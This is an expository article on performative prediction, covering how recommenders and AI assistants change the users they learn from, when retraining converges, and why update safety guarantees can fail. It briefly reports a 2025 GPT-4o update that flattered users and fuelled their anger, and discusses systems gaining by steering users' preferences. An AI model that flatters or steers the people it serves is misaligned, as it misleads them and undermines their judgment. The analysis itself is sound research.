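# Safety guarantees when an AI system changes the preferences it serves

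## How a deployed system changes the people it learns from

Recommender systems and AI assistants learn from the people who use them. A video platform fits its model to what visitors watched, and a chatbot company trains on users' ratings. What the system shows or tells people also changes some users' habits, beliefs or wishes. The company then trains its next model on data from these changed users, so it has caused part of the change in its own data. This makes it harder to show that a new version is safe, because the evidence for approving it comes from before its release.

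At a hypothetical news app, engineers build a new recommender in March and test it on a sample of February's readers. Complaints stay level, and the company approves the update. From April the new version puts more crime stories at the top of the page. Some readers start to like them, some come to think their city is more dangerous than it is, and others leave. By June the app serves a population that nobody tested. The engineers measured February's readers correctly, but the update then changed those readers.

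A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave machine learning a mathematical framework for such predictions in *Performative Prediction*, first circulated in 2020. In their opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, contrast a video that people watch because a platform predicted they would like it with a road that fills up because a traffic service called it empty.

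### Drift from outside, shift from inside

Much of the change in a company's data is *exogenous drift*, which would have happened whatever system the company had deployed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. *Endogenous shift* is change that the deployed system causes. It need not be bad. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its own data because drivers brake when they hear it.

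Usually both happen at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the data that arise in response to it, Pₜ is the data that come from outside, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from outside. The formula treats the two parts as separate, which is convenient but sometimes wrong. For example, an election may bring new readers to the app and also change D itself by making existing readers more responsive to alarming headlines.

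A separate distinction is between changing who uses a system and changing what a given person wants or believes. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of the inputs x *covariate shift*, and a change in the outcome y that goes with a given x *concept shift*. Krueger and colleagues give examples of both from news. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and loses moderate ones, so its readership changes even if no individual reader does. Seeing a fake story, however, changes what a reader believes, because it makes the story seem more accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes both kinds of shift in hospitals. A triage system can change which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms indicate. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps them well,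 so the same patient record then goes with a different outcome.

An average click rate may not show whether an app changed its readers' tastes or drove some readers away. Suppose an app has 1,000 readers, half of whom click on crime stories 60% of the time and half 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. If half of the readers in the 20% group leave, the average rises to about 47%, although nobody's taste has changed. The average also rises to 47% if everyone stays but comes to like crime stories more, so that each reader's click rate goes up by seven points.

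Clicks are also weak evidence of what anyone wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes up Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that one cannot reliably infer preferences from actions, since a person may watch a video because it caught their eye, without preferring it to another. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a further difficulty in interpreting clicks after a temporary campaign to promote one category of content. Engagement with the category can stay high after the campaign ends because the recommender has finally gathered data on a taste it had seldom tested, so a lasting rise in clicks may not mean that the user's preferences have changed.

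Random assignment avoids some of this. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose an AI for the next such conversation, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Because assignment was random, the partner caused this gap. It is less clear how much of the gap is a shift towards AI, because no group went without a conversation. Before the conversation, 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had already chosen the AI. The chatbot group therefore ended roughly where participants had started, and most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and were then more willing to choose a human.

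To say that a system changed someone's preferences, one therefore needs a baseline. The *inaction baseline* is how a user's preferences would have developed without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar comparison to cap a system's influence. It compares how preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a reference policy. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, it compares the choices that people would make in a fixed situation. Somebody still has to pick the reference. It can't be the user's preferences on the first day, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent that.

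### The distribution map and two meanings of "best"

The theory centers on the *distribution map*, a function D that gives, for each model θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that deploying θ produces. A data point z is a pair (x, y), such as a reader's history and whether the reader clicked. In its basic form the map has no memory, so the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the company deploys it. This is a strong assumption for preference change, since a reader who has seen a year of crime stories may respond differently from a newcomer, and several extensions drop it. The company normally doesn't know D and sees data only for models it has deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies the literature by how much information about the map is available.

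*Sensitivity* is how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

The left side is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The right side uses the Euclidean distance between parameters. If ε is 0, the model has no influence. A different choice of distance would give a different sensitivity, so the number means little unless the distance is stated.

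Now let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, the penalty that model θ incurs on data point z, and let Risk(θ, P) be its average loss on data from a distribution P. Ordinary machine learning holds P fixed. Under performativity the relevant quantity is the *performative risk*, the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are then two ways for a model to be the best one. A model *s* is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it produces:

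Risk(*s*, D(*s*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(*s*)) for every θ

*Retraining*, also called repeated risk minimization, means fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploying it, and repeating. Retraining from a stable model returns the same model. A model *o* is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, counting how each would change the data:

Risk(*o*, D(*o*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

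A deployed model is stable if no other model would perform better on the data that result from deploying it, and optimal if no other model would perform better when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

The stable model and the optimal model can differ, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. In it, x is either +1 or −1, the model puts the chance of heads at ½ + θx, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx, so the prediction slightly tilts the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are about 0.222 and 0.25. The optimal model overstates the tilt, predicting 0.25 when the true tilt, once the model is in use, is 0.225. It still has the lowest loss because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

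A company can test whether its model is stable by collecting data under that model, refitting, and checking whether the fit improves. It has no comparable test for optimality, because data gathered under one model generally don't show how people would respond to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe. If retraining produces the same model, the company learns that the model suits its present users, but not how they came to be that way or whether another model would have served them better.

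### The older quarrel over economic forecasts

Economists argued about this loop long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that a forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it, so theory and statistics alone could never forecast an economy. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case, in which a solvent bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. The false prophet then cites the failure as proof of having been right. Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), separately, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Suppose a published forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, and a forecast at that point comes true even after it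 is published.

The proof shows that such a forecast exists but gives no way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters would need to know R, including how much people believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, such a forecast may not even exist unless the public prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. A performatively stable model is a fixed point in the same sense as the 1954 forecast. Retraining is a way to look for such a model by trial and error, without knowing R.

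### One story, one number

An example with a single number is enough to work the later arguments by hand. A news app carries sensational stories, and θ is the chance, between 0 and 1, that its model gives to a user's clicking on one. The higher θ is, the more prominently the app displays the story. The actual chance of a click becomes

0.4 + 0.5θ

The 0.4 is interest that doesn't depend on the model, and the 0.5 is the strength of the app's influence. With a prediction of 0, the story sits at the bottom of the page and 40% of users still click; with a prediction of 1, it fills the top and 90% do. In the notation above, D(θ) is the distribution in which a click occurs with probability 0.4 + 0.5θ. If two predictions differ by 0.1, the click chances differ by 0.05. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two such distributions is the difference in their click chances, so the map has a sensitivity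 of 0.5 in that distance. If an election raised the 0.4 to 0.5 for a month, that would be exogenous drift, while any change through the 0.5θ term is endogenous shift.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses an example of the same form, in which the time people spend on a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how long the platform predicted they would watch.

The formula doesn't show why clicks go up. People may click on whatever is at the top of the page, without any change in their tastes. Seeing such stories every day may have made them want more, or the readers who dislike them may have left. Any of these explanations will do for predicting clicks, but judging whether the app has harmed anyone requires knowing which ones are true.

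### What an update guarantee rests on

An *update guarantee* is a statement that, with a chosen probability, a new model or policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) meets a safety limit or is no worse than the current one. Engineers derive it by measuring the new version on a sample and adding a margin for sampling error. They approve the update if the total is within the limit.

Suppose the news app must ensure that at most 5% of users come away from a session believing something false. The engineers draw 10,000 of last month's users at random, give each one session with the new version, and find that 3% come away with a false belief. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent observations, gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true rate among last month's users is then at most 4.2%, so the update passes. A larger sample would shrink the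 margin, but the result would still apply only to last month's users after one session with the new version.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that locates the gap. Let φ be the current model and θ the candidate:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the candidate's loss on existing data, and they call lowering it "learning". The bracket is the change in loss caused by the candidate's effect on the data, and they call lowering that "steering". A test on existing data estimates the first term. However much data we have from D(φ), we can't determine the bracket without an assumption about how users respond. The usual assumption, often unstated, is that users don't respond. A short live trial is better because it catches immediate reactions, but it misses those that take months to build up or that spread from one user to another.

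Companies' real approval tests are mostly less formal than this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. They included evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The dataset results looked good and the test users liked the model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company explains that it had no measurement aimed at sycophancy. The episode shows how much weight an approval can place on the reactions of a few people over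 a short time. It isn't evidence of endogenous shift, because OpenAI doesn't claim that the release changed its users.

### What is in dispute

Three questions come out of this loop.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles when the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Hardt extended the result to strong influence, provided that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and that the company restrains each refit with a suitable penalty.

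A system can gain by changing its users whenever some people remain easier to predict or please than others, even after retraining has settled. Whether that gain counts as harm depends on which preferences set the standard: the user's earlier ones, their later ones, or those they would have had if the system had not acted (the inaction baseline).

Update guarantees that assume users don't respond to the system can fail when users do respond. The proposed fix is to include the system's influence on users in the calculation, which requires some limit on how strong that influence is.

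Much of the remaining disagreement is over facts, namely how strongly deployed systems change people and whether anyone can measure the change before the next update goes out.

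## When retraining converges under weak influence

Retraining could in principle go on forever, since each new model changes the data, which then requires another model. Perdomo and colleagues worked out how weak the system's influence on the data must be for retraining to converge.

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits D(θ), so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Their theorem has three conditions:

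- The distribution map is ε-sensitive in Wasserstein-1 distance, as defined above. If two models are close together, they produce similar data.
- The loss is *β-smooth*. Its gradient, which is its slope with respect to the model's parameters, changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit, and likewise when the parameters do.
- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*. Plotted against the parameters, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It therefore has a single lowest point, and at a distance a from that point its slope is at least γa.

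Under these conditions, any two models θ and φ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model *s*, and after t rounds of retraining from any starting model θ₀

‖θₜ − *s*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − *s*‖

Mathematicians call this linear convergence, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The product εβ measures how strongly a change in the model pushes on the next fit through its effect on the data, and the curvature γ limits how far that push can move the fit.

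Strong convexity is the most restrictive of the three for modern systems. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies it, and Perdomo and colleagues used that model in their simulations. A large neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the model's predictions. Squared error meets this requirement for any kind of model. But the variant measures sensitivity with a different distance, the Pearson χ² divergence, so its ε is not comparable with the one used here.

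### Why successive models get closer together

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance r apart, and supposes that each is deployed to its own copy of the population.

1. By sensitivity, the two resulting datasets are at most εr apart.
2. On φ's data the loss has zero slope at G(φ), because that is its lowest point. Now keep the model at G(φ) but switch to θ's data. The data have moved by at most εr on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β, so the slope at G(φ) is now at most εβr.
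3. On θ's data the lowest point is G(θ). By strong convexity, a slope of at most εβr means that G(φ) is at most εβr/γ away from G(θ).

(If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, its slope need not be zero, but an inequality does the same job.)

When εβ/γ is below 1, one round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a single point. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged and so wouldn't bring them closer together. This proof assumes more than the 1954 proof about economic forecasts, but it gives a procedure for finding the fixed point.

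### The click example, round by round

In the news app, the chance of a click is 0.4 + 0.5θ. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is simply the sensitivity, 0.5. Retraining sets each new prediction to the click rate observed under the last one. Suppose the app starts with a prediction of 0:

| Retrainings so far | Prediction | Click rate it produces | Distance of prediction from 0.8 |
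|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each retraining halves the distance, and seven bring the prediction within 0.01 of its limit. This is exactly the rate in the theorem. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that no faster rate holds in general for retraining that uses only the latest data.

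At the limit, the model predicts that 80% of users will click, and 80% do. If the engineers refit the model, it predicts 80% again. But the click rate has doubled from 40%, and data collected under the final model don't show the earlier rate. An engineer who looked only at recent data could easily mistake 80% for the users' natural level of interest.

The starting point doesn't matter either. An app that began by predicting 1 would go through 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 and also end at 0.8. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting point also fades when outside events affect the apps. If two apps start from different predictions and then face the same events, their predictions converge on each other, even if neither app ever settles because of those events.

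Convergence depends on the size of the influence, not its direction. If prominence put readers off, so that the click rate was 0.9 − 0.5θ, predictions starting from 0 would go 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625, alternating above and below 0.6 as they approach it.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In the simplest, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½, and always 1 otherwise. A traffic service whose predictions every driver follows would behave this way, with 1 standing for a jam and 0 for a clear road. When it predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, so retraining gives a prediction of 0. Everyone then takes the road and causes a jam, so retraining gives a prediction of 1. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and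 no stable model exists. The map from θ to outcomes has no finite sensitivity, because a tiny change in θ around ½ can change every outcome.

Weak influence does not guarantee that retraining converges if the loss lacks strong convexity. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is 0. If y is positive, the best fit is −1, which makes the next y negative, and then the best fit is 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that each refit has to improve the fit by more than the resulting shift in the data worsens it, and convexity alone doesn't ensure this.

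The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a sharp corner. Retraining then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), again for any positive ε.

Finally, the influence may be too strong for retraining to converge. Suppose a platform predicts that someone will spend θ minutes on a video, the person then spends 1 + εθ minutes, and the loss is squared error. If ε = 1, each retraining adds a minute to the prediction and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, predictions that start at 0 go to 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. A stable point exists at −1, but retraining moves away from it. Hardt's penalty on each refit is meant for cases like this.

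These examples show that retraining can fail when a condition is not met, but it does not always fail. In the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features to get a better score. The data come from 18,357 real people, but the applicants' reactions are simulated. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Only the run with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so retraining also worked somewhat beyond the range the theorem covers.

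Khorsandi and colleagues also extend the proven range a little by fitting each new model to the average of the last two datasets instead of the latest one. In their variant of the theorem, this raises the limit on the ratio that corresponds to εβ/γ from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging might help when predictions overshoot. For example, if the click rate were 1 − θ, ordinary retraining from 0 would alternate between 1 and 0. With averaging, the predictions would go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and settle at 0.5.

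The theorem also assumes that the company sees the whole distribution, but in practice it sees only a sample. For samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), half the original threshold, and they prove only that retraining very probably ends up near the stable model. The click example doesn't meet this condition because its ε is exactly half the original threshold. Their bound on the sample size also grows steeply with the number of variables in each data point. With ten variables, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

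Several companies may also retrain on the same population. For this case, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, use the condition that the squares of the companies' individual εβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. Four news apps with a ratio of 0.5 each would fail this condition because their squares add up to exactly 1, although each app would satisfy it alone. The sensitivity in each ratio also covers changes in the other companies' models, so a company can't work out its sensitivity from its own updates.

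### How far a stable model can be from the optimal one

If a stable model were always close to the optimal one, a company could retrain until its model settled and stop worrying about the difference. Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. Then any stable model *s* and any optimal model *o* satisfy

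‖*o* − *s*‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

On the stable model's own data, *s* has the lowest loss, so by strong convexity the loss of *o* is higher by at least (γ/2)‖*o* − *s*‖². The loss of *o* on its own data is no higher than the loss of *s* on its own data. The loss of *o* must therefore rise by at least (γ/2)‖*o* − *s*‖² when it is tested on the stable model's data instead of its own. The difference between the two datasets can raise it by at most Lε‖*o* − *s*‖, and combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

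The bound is useful when the sensitivity ε is small. In the click example, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound equals ε. If ε were 0.05, the bound would locate the optimal prediction quite precisely. But ε is 0.5, so the bound only places the optimum between 0.3 and 1, which is most of the possible range. The actual optimum is 1.

Bounding the distance between two models also doesn't bound how bad the stable one is. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the *highest* performative risk. This happens with the coin from the previous section if it has no tilt of its own (μ = 0), the influence is raised to ε = 0.75, and θ is restricted to between −0.5 and 0.5. Retraining then meets every condition for convergence. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model settles at θ = 0, where it predicts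 a fair coin, the coin is fair, and the expected loss is 0.25. This is the worst model available. With θ = 0.5, the model predicts heads with certainty when x = 1, the coin then lands heads 87.5% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.125.

### Users who remember

The distribution map used so far has no memory, so it can't represent a lasting change of taste. Suppose the news app has settled at 0.8 and the company goes back to predicting 0. According to the formula, the click rate immediately falls from 80% to 40%, as if readers had never seen the stories.

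Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, and Tr is called the transition map. In one of their examples, the population moves only part of the way towards its eventual response in each round:

dₜ = (1 − δ) dₜ₋₁ + δ D(θₜ)

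Suppose the app's readers behave like this with δ = 0.2, and the company retrains every month starting from a click rate of 40%. The rate rises to 44%, then 47.6%, then 50.8%. It still approaches 80%, but takes 36 months to come within one percentage point of it, compared with 6 months without memory. If the company then goes back to predicting 0, the rate falls to 72% after one month and is still just above 50% after six.

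Memory can take other forms. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, some groups react to the current model while others react to older ones. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, model memory in each individual, whose next state depends on their last one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the data depend in any way on every model deployed so far, as a listener's habits may depend on years of music recommendations. They look for a stable *sequence* of models, one where no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

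With memory, stability becomes a property of a pair. The model must be the best fit to the current population, and the population must have stopped changing under that model. Brown and colleagues call the transition map *ε-jointly sensitive* if

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε ‖θ − θ′‖

They prove that retraining converges linearly to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Since β is never smaller than γ, ε must be below ½. Their example shows why the old condition is not enough. In it, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome, and the loss is squared error. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the last outcome counts twice, once through people's memory and once through the model. Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε. If ε = 0.6, the old condition holds, but the gap grows by 20% every round.

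This condition is poorly suited to lasting preferences. The same ε limits both the model's influence and the strength of memory, so the difference between two populations under the same model must shrink by more than half by the next retraining. The app's readers keep 80% of their old behaviour each month, so they fail this test, even though the calculation above shows that retraining converges for them. If the company retrained every four months instead, readers would keep about 41% of their old behaviour between updates, and the condition would hold.

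Brown and colleagues also simulate this kind of waiting, with loan applicants who react at different speeds. Keeping each model in place until every applicant had reacted to it took fewer retrainings but more time overall. They prove that, for this form of memory, the original condition, εβ/γ below 1, is enough for retraining to converge. The wait required depends on the setting. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works. They know of no solution when the data must come from real users who adapt slowly.

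A company also cannot easily check whether it meets the condition. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure how sensitive it is. They advise reading their results as a conditional claim that retraining is sensible if people's response is not too sensitive to history or to the model.

If ε is below 1 and the company keeps one model in place, the population converges to a distribution that depends only on that model, regardless of who the users were at the start. Under the stricter condition for retraining, the final model doesn't depend on the starting population either, so in this theory memory delays change but never makes it permanent.

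Some preference change may be permanent. Suppose that readers' interest in sensational stories rises with exposure and never falls, so that the click rate is the higher of 0.4 + 0.5θ and its previous level. Retraining from 0 still leads to 80%. But if the company then goes back to predicting 0, the rate stays at 80%, whereas it would stay at 40% for readers who had never seen the stories. The long-run click rate under the same model therefore depends on what the company deployed before. Because a difference between two populations can persist without shrinking, ε is at least 1 and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

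## The case that retraining also settles under strong influence

Doctors often treat a patient only if the predicted risk of disease exceeds a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then decide whether the patient is treated, and so greatly change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, use this example to argue that the weak, smooth influence that Perdomo and colleagues assumed in 2020 is often absent in practice.

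Work from 2026 extends the convergence results to strong influence in two ways. Farina and Perdomo let the company choose at random among many models instead of deploying one. Hardt keeps a single model but penalizes large predictions and assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

### Why one stable model can be hard to find

Even when influence is strong, at least one stable model exists if the loss is convex, the data change continuously with the model, and the permitted models form a closed, bounded and convex set. But the proof gives no practical way to find one.

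Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding a stable model becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of computational problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The best-known is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so an efficient general method for finding stable models could also be used to find Nash equilibria efficiently, which computer scientists doubt is possible.

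One of their constructions shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any function T whose fixed point is hard to find. Let the loss be squared error, and let people respond to model θ with the outcome

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

for some small λ. Retraining replaces θ with this outcome, so a model is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. Making λ smaller brings εβ/γ closer to 1 without changing which models are stable, although a company then needs more precision to recognize one. A population's response can thus encode any fixed-point problem.

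Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that the number of refits can grow exponentially with the number of parameters if a company learns about the population only by deploying models and refitting them. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and it applies to every strategy of this kind, not just plain retraining.

### Regret and mixtures of past models

Farina and Perdomo's earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoids this difficulty by asking for less than a single stable model. Suppose the company keeps all the models it has deployed, θ₁ to θ_T, and picks one of them at random for each prediction, with equal chances. This *mixture* is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces:

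average of Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) for every θ

Both averages are taken over the T models. The mixture is stable up to an error η if the left side exceeds the right by at most η.

The way to obtain such a mixture comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must predict while data are still arriving. An algorithm's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

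Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that Regret(T)/T goes to zero no matter what data arrive, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the current model.

In the traffic example from the previous section, the road jams (outcome 1) if the service predicts less than ½ and stays clear (outcome 0) otherwise. If the service retrains on the latest day only, it is wrong every time. Its squared loss is 1 per day, whereas a constant prediction of ½ would have lost ¼ per day on the same outcomes, so the service's regret grows by ¾ each day.

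If the service retrains on all past days, which online-learning researchers call *follow the leader*, it predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, approaching ½. Its regret is about 2.5 after 100 rounds and 3.1 after 1,000, so its average regret falls from 0.025 to 0.003. No single stable model exists, but the mixture of its past models is then very nearly stable and, in this example, also close to optimal.

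The road still jams on half of all days, however, so it never settles. Retraining settles only in the sense that the data the company has collected give it no reason to prefer another fixed prediction. The single model that best fits those data predicts ½. If the company replaced the mixture with that model, the road would always be clear, the next refit would predict 0, and the loop would start again.

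### Why the proof needs no limit on the influence

The main theorem is that, for any distribution map, the uniform mixture over the models produced by any no-regret algorithm is performatively stable to within Regret(T)/T.

To prove it, take any rival model θ. In round t the company deploys θₜ and then draws a data point zₜ from D(θₜ). Let eₜ be the loss of θₜ on zₜ minus the rival's loss on zₜ, and let mₜ be the average of this difference over the distribution D(θₜ).

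1. The mixture's expected disadvantage against the rival is the average of m₁ to m_T. The company can't observe these numbers, because it sees only one draw from each distribution.
2. The average of e₁ to e_T is at most Regret(T)/T, by the definition of regret.
3. Once the company has fixed θₜ, the data point zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so eₜ equals mₜ on average. The differences mₜ − eₜ behave like winnings in a fair game: whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the next one is zero. The running total of such winnings is a *martingale*, and its expected value stays at zero.
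4. In expectation, the mixture's disadvantage is therefore at most Regret(T)/T. Since the rival was arbitrary, this holds for every rival.

The proof uses the distribution map only in the third step, as the source of each draw, so the map can jump or respond to the model with any strength. The algorithm's guarantee already covers an adversary who reacts to each model, and a population that reacts to each model can do no worse than that adversary. To cover a single run instead of an average over runs, the proof needs a smoothness condition on the loss and adds a margin proportional to 1/√T.

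Game theory has a similar way around the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria. If every player runs a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed choice in advance. Computers can find these equilibria efficiently. A stable mixture has to pass the same kind of test against one fixed rival at a time, but it doesn't have to be a fixed point of retraining.

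### The number of rounds and the number of releases

The paper compares its rates with earlier results for single models. The entries below show how fast the error shrinks after T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Setting | One stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| εβ/γ below 1, smooth and strongly convex loss | 1/T | 1/T |
| εβ/γ above 1 by a fixed amount, same kind of loss | PPAD-complete | 1/T |
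| Any distribution map, convex loss | May not exist | 1/√T |
| Any distribution map, squared or log loss | May not exist | 1/T |

Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 rounds at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one. Log loss is the usual loss for predicting probabilities, so the last row applies to many ordinary click predictors.

Each round requires a new deployment, which may be the main obstacle. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform can collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore designed a method that needs few releases. After each release, the method finds the direction in which the loss falls on the resulting data and uses it to rule out part of the remaining range of models. The company then computes the mixture's weights without further deployments.

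For a model with d parameters and a permitted error η, this takes roughly d·log(1/η) releases, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. With 10 parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 releases, ignoring constant factors. With a million parameters, it gives several million, so the method suits only small models.

When εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can also replace the mixture this method finds with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average, and that model is itself stable. The results for mixtures are therefore consistent with the older theory in the cases it covered.

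The theorem allows any distribution map, but it requires a loss for which a suitable no-regret algorithm exists, which generally means a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity even a stable mixture may not exist. In their example, the outcome always equals the prediction θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when the prediction is far from the outcome. Every mixture then has a loss of 1, and some fixed prediction would do better by at least ¼ on the outcomes that mixture produces. Large neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so for them this guarantee has the same gap as the 2020 theorem.

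### When data depend on every past model

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses the same proof to show that when users remember, a no-regret algorithm produces a stable sequence of the kind described in the previous section, again up to Regret(T)/T. The result covers both the gradual response studied by Brown and colleagues and the mixture of internal and external change studied by Lee and Zrnic.

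The guarantee even covers readers whose interest in sensational stories never falls, to whom the earlier convergence theorem didn't apply. But the company learns little about these readers from it. Once retraining has permanently raised their click rate, the sequence counts as stable because no fixed prediction would have matched their clicks much better. The comparison doesn't include how the same readers would have behaved if the company had always predicted 0.

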